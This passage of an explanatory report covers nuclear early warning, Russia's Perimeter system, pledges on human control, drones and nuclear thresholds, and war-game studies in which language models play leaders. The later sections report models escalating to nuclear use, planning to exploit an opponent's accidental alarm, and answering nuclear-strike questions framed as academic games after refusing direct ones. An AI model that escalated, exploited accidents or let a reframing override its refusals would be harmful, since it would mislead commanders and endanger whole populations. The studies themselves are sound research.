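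Petrov's point about the five missiles fits into the same calculation. If one real attack in 50 began with so few missiles, and nine false alarms in ten showed so few, such a warning would be false 4,500 times for every time it was real, instead of 100. Software could make this adjustment too, but somebody would have to supply the figure of one in 50. That would be difficult because nobody has data on how nuclear wars begin, and simulated crises are a poor substitute.

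The risk of an attack is higher in a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be real. But even if attacks are ten times as likely, 10 out of 11 alarms are still false, and frightened leaders may well believe them anyway.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for sending launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack has killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985, long before modern AI. Its best-documented part is a set of command missiles, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders directly to the silos.

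Accounts differ on how much of the rest is automatic.

| Step | Most likely arrangement | Competing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Leaders authorise a reserve command post through the preliminary command | None |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Automatic sensors for shock, light and radiation | Engineers considered such sensors but never installed them |
| Establishing that the leadership is gone | A check of links to the General Staff | Engineers never installed automatic monitoring |
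| Decision to launch | Duty officers in a bunker | The system decides by itself |
| Passing on the order | Automatic broadcast from the command missiles | None |

The claim that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently comes partly from Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel whose view is reported by Russian Defense Policy, a blog that summarises Russian military writing. Soviet documents cited by Podvig show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on in a dangerous period and telling the adversary, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea had too little support, and according to the documents the system never operated that way. The documents are better evidence than Timoshenko's article, although Podvig adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the bunker's operators would have.

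Perimeter's later history is also uncertain. Timoshenko wrote that it came off combat duty in 1995, but Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and "even improved". He didn't say how it had been improved, so his remark isn't evidence that Russia has added AI to it.

Perimeter might make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning can activate the system and wait, knowing Russia can still retaliate even if he dies. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises an article in Wired, the Russian government believes having the system and publicising it makes nuclear war less likely.

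The arrangement's weakness is the limited information available to the person in the bunker, who IEEE Spectrum relays could be a senior minister or "a 25-year-old junior officer fresh out of military academy". The system keeps a human in the loop, but that person has lost contact with the General Staff and knows little beyond what the sensors report, and so has much less basis for doubting the machine than Petrov had.

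### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France have made the strongest national commitment. In July 2022 they submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes their promise to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review repeated most of this wording and promised a human "in the loop".

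The word "informing" extends the promise from the decision itself to the warning and advice that come before it, but "critical" limits which actions count. An officer who confirms an attack to the president is clearly performing a critical action. It is less clear whether the promise covers software that discards nine-tenths of the satellite data before any officer sees them, and the three governments decide that for themselves. The State Department included the wording in the February 2023 version of its Political Declaration on military AI but left it out of the revised text that November.

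On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such commitment China had made jointly with the United States. It covers only the decision, not the information on which the decision is based. If a president ordered a launch because software had wrongly detected 200 incoming missiles, both governments could still say that a human had been in control.

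American law offers some protection at the launch stage. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. The policy carries no penalty. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have gone further by barring spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The latest attempt is the Senate committee's defence bill of June 2026, which would forbid using AI for a launch decision. None of these measures limits the use of AI in early warning.

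Russia's position is less definite. A UN resolution of December 2025 notes the declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Russia's general papers on military AI endorse human control, but they also allow intervention by an undefined "upper-level control system", wording that would be worrying if applied to nuclear forces. Russian practice may be more cautious than these papers suggest. The European Leadership Network quotes a Russian account in which radars and command posts detected a launch, but staff analysed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the detection was valid.

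### The UN resolution of 2025

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution isn't binding, but it covers more of the nuclear command process than any of the national promises.

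| Text | Warning | Advice | Decision | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | If "critical" to informing the decision | If "critical" to informing the decision | Yes | If "critical" to executing the decision |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Not expressly |
| US defence act for 2025 | Not expressly | Not expressly | Assumes that the president decides | Positive human action |
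| UN resolution, 2025 | Where it is part of the command system | Where it is part of the command system | Yes | Yes |

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it. China did not vote against it, but *Global governance of the AI–nuclear nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, records that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

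The opponents' reasons are only partly clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general, but Klare thinks the same outlook lay behind its vote on the nuclear resolution.

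The votes of Britain and France are surprising because both had already promised most of what the Assembly asked for. They may have objected to the form of the resolution, which turns a voluntary promise into a demand, extends it beyond "critical" actions, and asks governments to tell international forums how they keep control. It also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which no nuclear power likes to endorse. A government could keep people in charge of its arsenal and still vote against such a text, so the vote is weak evidence that any of the nine wants to automate launches.

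The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, and RSIS considers this forum for dialogue the main result. The voluntary text from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña suggests arrangements for crisis communication, but Russia, China and the United States did not endorse it.

### Drones and the nuclear threshold

Conventional drones can also bring a nuclear power closer to using its weapons. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia received reliable data that ballistic missiles had been launched at it or its allies. In November 2024 Russia added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", such as aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, provided that they cross the Russian border. Another provision treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint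 attack, which seems to refer to Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

The doctrine does not define "massive", but the number of drones alone is evidently not decisive. In March 2025 Russia said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. Podvig suggests that Russia may have included launch on warning in its doctrine to make an attacker less certain. Including it for that reason would not make it the preferred option. The geography that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions before retaliating has not changed.

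Ukraine tested the threshold more directly on 1 June 2025, when its security service attacked several bases for Russia's long-range bombers. Agents had hidden small drones in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. Ukraine said that pilots flew them over mobile networks and that software took over when a drone lost its signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that the drones had struck about 20 and destroyed around ten.

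Ukraine had an ordinary military reason for the attack, because these bombers had been firing cruise missiles at its cities, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. The attack probably didn't meet the new condition on mass air attack, because the drones took off inside Russia and never crossed the border. It came closer to meeting an older condition, which covers attacks on military sites whose loss would undermine Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and it retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

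This is decent evidence that Russia's real threshold is higher than a literal reading of the doctrine suggests, but it doesn't show that every conventional attack on nuclear forces is safe. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Losing a radar can be more dangerous than losing a bomber, because it leaves leaders less able to tell whether a nuclear attack is under way. Russia also has little backup for its radars. In March 2025 *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, the website of Podvig's project, reported that the country seemed to have only three early-warning satellites left.

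### Does AI in early warning buy time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that faster analysis gives leaders longer to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Staff need six minutes to confirm the warning, five to connect the leaders and ten to launch their own missiles, so the leaders have nine minutes to decide. If software confirms the warning in one minute, they have 14.

Some past errors support this argument. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket from Norway and apparently raised an alarm, although Norway had announced the launch. The notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. Software that compared each launch with announced ones could have identified the rocket in seconds. Image recognition trained on difficult lighting might also have prevented the 1983 alarm.

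Neither improvement needs an AI to judge whether a war has begun, which is the use critics fear most. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, describes their central worry that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. The false alarms in the title came from a faulty chip in an American warning computer. Staff could compare the computer's missile counts with data from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. That check is harder if the software has found a faint pattern across thousands of signals, because no human can see the pattern in any single signal.

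*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that greater reliance on AI could cause both false alarms and missed attacks. Klare adds that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and lead to a hasty launch. An enemy could corrupt the data deliberately, as could a third party trying to start a war between two others.

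Verifying the software's output by other means may also use up the time saved. If it takes officers five minutes, the leaders are back to nine minutes. The leaders keep the full 14 minutes only if officers skip that step, and then they are considering a warning that nobody has checked. They might use the extra time well, by asking why an enemy would attack now or by calling the other government. But discussing a false report for longer can also make it seem more credible.

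Soviet planners found it more dependable to gain time by building forces that could retaliate after an attack. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government with such forces can wait until the missiles land to decide whether to retaliate. This option is expensive and offers little reassurance to a country with a small arsenal or vulnerable command posts, so faster warning will remain appealing.

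AI is easiest to justify where it can only cast doubt on an alarm. A program might match a track to an announced research launch and show the officer the announcement. Officers would still need a separate, human-checked source before they confirmed an attack to the leadership. Such a program could wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, and officers might believe it. A country that can retaliate later would lose some missiles and a few minutes through that mistake, whereas believing a false alarm could start a war.

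## War games and simulations of escalation

Armies have not yet fought each other mainly with autonomous weapons, so researchers studying whether automation makes escalation more likely rely on theory, war games with human players, and simulations in which language models play national leaders.

### How two automated forces could escalate

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a crisis in which two countries have deployed drone swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can respond. If one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other detects a real attack and fires back. Neither country can test in advance how the swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

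Interactions between commercial programs have already produced absurd results. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing software raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to losses of about $1 trillion on American stock markets, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Scharre (Foreign Policy, 2018) calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

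Whether such an exchange grows depends on how large each reply is compared with the attack that prompted it:

**latest reply = first attack × (reply ratio)ⁿ**

Here n is the number of replies so far. Suppose that a false alarm makes one side launch ten drones. With invented reply ratios and speeds, the latest reply one minute later would be:

| Reply ratio | One reply every 5 seconds | One reply every 30 seconds |
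|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Less than 1 drone | About 6 drones |
| 1 | 10 drones | 10 drones |
| 1.5 | About 1,300 drones | About 23 drones |

The exchange dies out at any speed if the ratio is below one, but it grows if the ratio is above one, and its speed then determines how far it escalates before a person can intervene.

Drones are slower than trading software, though. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to cover one kilometre, and a swarm would run out of drones long before the thirteenth exchange. The stock-market comparison better fits jamming, cyber attacks, or swarms facing each other at very short range.

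### Limits and cheap losses

Altmann and Sauer partly accept the objection that commanders would not field weapons that behave like this. Autonomous weapons might attack their own side faster than anyone could stop them, which gives armies a selfish reason to keep people involved. Altmann and Sauer also expect no such spiral if only one side has these weapons.

Commanders could keep the reply ratio below one, for instance by letting software shoot down incoming drones but never attack their launch sites. Such limits may not survive competition. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only in areas where events move faster than humans can react, such as electronic warfare. He conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were willing to delegate more.

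Another objection is that losing machines provokes governments less than losing people. The Polish incursion of September 2025 might have been harder to contain if pilots had died. But force is also easier to use when no crew is at risk. In an invented example, crewed aircraft cause ten incidents, each with a 2 per cent chance of escalating, so the expected number of escalations is 0.2. If drones halve that chance but cause 30 incidents, the expected number rises to 0.3. Nobody has measured the real figures.

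Altmann and Sauer add that cheap swarms are hard to defend against, which gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that, politically, people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. If so, a war between machines might start easily and last a long time.

### RAND's war game

RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these ideas in a war game for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players could set their forces to different levels of autonomy, and they used these settings to signal resolve. This makes strategic sense because a government that hands decisions to a machine makes it harder for itself to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason.

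In RAND's war game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings could hold if an enemy notices whose lives are at risk, while an ally cares more about whether the forces are present.

One game can show that a path to escalation is plausible, but not how often forces would take it. Even if just one crisis in ten escalated this way, a single game would still have a one-in-ten chance of showing it. Someone also has to decide how the imaginary machines behave, so the outcome partly reflects that person's assumptions. RAND calls its work exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios.

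CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more rigorous design, a series of crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and CSIS varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. This can separate the effect of that knowledge from chance, but it measures how people react to a rival's AI, not how two AI systems react to each other.

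### The first language-model studies

In 2024 researchers began to publish studies in which language models made the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five publicly available models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. Each model played a country's decision-makers, with options ranging from trade agreements to cyber attacks and nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences.

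All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers, though most of the models produced them. When software advises a commander, the outliers matter more than the average, and most short tests would not catch software that gives sensible advice 99 times and then recommends a nuclear strike.

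Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on the study, compared the models to Curtis LeMay, a famously aggressive American general of the Cold War. According to The Decoder, she said, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," and added that her team didn't really know why.

Schneider also worked on a 2024 study led by Max Lamparth, which compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The study reports considerable agreement between the models and the experts as well as significant differences, although Payne summarises it as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six newer models with business students. The comparison is fair because the students had read the same briefings and chosen from the same options, but they are a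 poor substitute for ministers.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
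2. Each announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.
3. The program revealed both actions and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap. Combat wore down both sides' forces.
4. With a probability of 5 to 15 per cent, the program replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had acted learned that this was an accident.
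5. A side won outright if its lead in territory reached five points.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options up to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Counting self-play, each model filled 14 seats, so his percentages convert to these counts:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
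| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached a score of 450, the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats. Both figures appear in the paper, but the figure for use may be too high. A threat of strategic attack scores 850, so a model that went straight to that threat passed 450 without firing anything. In one game, Claude's stated reasoning described this threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

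The lack of concessions is harder to explain away. No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The models de-escalated only by using less force. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, so the threats mostly failed.

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Accidents become likely over a long crisis even if each one is improbable:

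**chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each nuclear-level action carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident, 20 such actions bring an 88 per cent chance of at least one. In Payne's tournament, 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. A model that always stops one step short of catastrophe is therefore not safe if it spends many turns at that step.

The rules also favoured aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and the models had access to results from earlier turns that showed this. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a side could launch first and win. A real leader would have to expect the other side to retaliate with its surviving missiles.

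### Deadlines, goals and the wording of prompts

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of six seats without a deadline and in all eight with one.

On turn 17 of one game against Gemini, for example, GPT-5.2 did what it had announced, and on turn 18 it did much less. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose a nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then enlarged. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of not following through.

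If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the eight deadline games is about 3 per cent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, so the higher stakes may account for some of the change. He could have separated the effects of deadlines and stakes by playing each scenario with and without a deadline.

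Payne suspects that training is the cause. Human raters reward models for cautious answers, which may teach a model to avoid escalation until the alternative is certain defeat. He acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) blames the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting a tolerable defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, so the texts include their threats but not their private doubts.

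League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose a third explanation, that the games themselves cause the escalation. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran three versions of a border crisis between nuclear powers:

- In the first, the models set their own goals. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
- In the second, one side also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
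- In the third, that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The models used nuclear weapons.

Each version had only a few runs, which League and Dawson say can't settle the matter. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. The third version suggests that a list of nuclear options isn't necessary for nuclear use, though it might still encourage it. League and Dawson want to vary the goals and the list separately over a few hundred runs, with the same model and scenario throughout. This experiment would be inexpensive and should come before any further claims about aggressive models.

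The language of a prompt may affect how far a model escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) tests nine models in a scenario where only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons. The models choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch, and the researchers vary only the language. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the question as an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a staff officer who calls the problem an exercise.

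### Advice, weapons and governments

These studies are most relevant to software that advises commanders. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that people already use such models to inform strategic discussions. An officer who asks for options "before the deadline" might get more aggressive ones than a colleague who leaves out those words. Neither would notice, because each sees only one answer. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but those promises would not prevent this, and experiments on automation bias suggest that some officers would follow the advice.

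A headquarters could test for this problem by putting the same crisis to a model with and without a deadline, with a modest goal and an ambitious one, and in several languages, then comparing the answers. Large differences would show that the advice depends on the staff's wording. Consistent answers would be less informative, because the model could be consistently wrong. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but inaccurate result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that no current method can verify that a model won't recommend catastrophic escalation.

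The simulations provide very little evidence about autonomous weapons. The chatbots in them weigh their country's reputation and predict what the enemy's president will do, which a drone that compares vehicles with stored images doesn't do. Such a drone can still contribute to escalation through the fast exchanges that Altmann and Sauer describe, but the simulations don't test those exchanges.

Games between AI models are also a poor guide to how real governments behave. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat such games as war games, because war games exist to study human judgement. Leaders have advisers, allies and families, and they can't start again after losing. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* finds that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation, and favours concrete scenarios that draw on doctrine and exercises with people.

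League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so researchers should study both. They are probably right. But in their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier, presumably because the model was repeating history. The more closely a simulated crisis resembles a famous one, the less useful it may be for forecasting the next crisis.

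### Ways to slow an escalation

Proposals to slow an automated clash try to prevent the first mistake, make replies smaller, or give people time to step in.

Hotlines let one government tell another that a strike was an accident. Washington and Moscow set theirs up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A hotline depends on the caller wanting to tell the truth and the other side believing it. In Payne's games, a model that had escalated by accident sometimes produced plans to exploit the opponent's alarm instead of correcting it. Advisory software that produced similar plans might give a government persuasive reasons not to use the hotline. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons keep secure records of what their operators saw and ordered. These records could make a truthful explanation easier to believe, though investigators would probably examine them only after the crisis.

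Notification means announcing exercises or launches in advance so that the other side doesn't mistake them for an attack. The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 suggests that a notice only helps if it reaches the people watching the radar. For automated forces, it would also have to reach the software.

Distance rules would keep opposing swarms apart. At 180 kilometres an hour, drones cover 500 metres in 10 seconds but need five minutes to cover 15 kilometres, which is enough time for an officer to look at a screen and call someone. Altmann and Sauer mention a stricter version, in which the leading military powers limit or rule out encounters between swarms and bar attacks on certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state with such swarms would accept the loss of capability. A ban on attacking nuclear weapons would restrict an army less than keeping its swarms away from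 the enemy, so governments could try to agree on that first.

**An automatic stand-down** would copy the circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast. A swarm might stop attacking after three replies within a minute and wait for an officer, while still shooting down incoming drones. In the example with a reply ratio of 1.5, this would limit the largest reply to about 34 drones. The evidence for circuit breakers comes from stock markets, where they helped contain the crash of 2010, but small crashes still happened daily when Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017. An exchange can halt every trader at once, but no authority can do that to two armies, so an enemy could keep attacking a swarm that had stopped, or deliberately provoke it into stopping.

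One advantage of distance rules over stand-downs is that the other side can check them. Autonomy is mostly software, so an army could turn it back on minutes after an inspector left. Radar can measure a swarm's distance without that army's permission.
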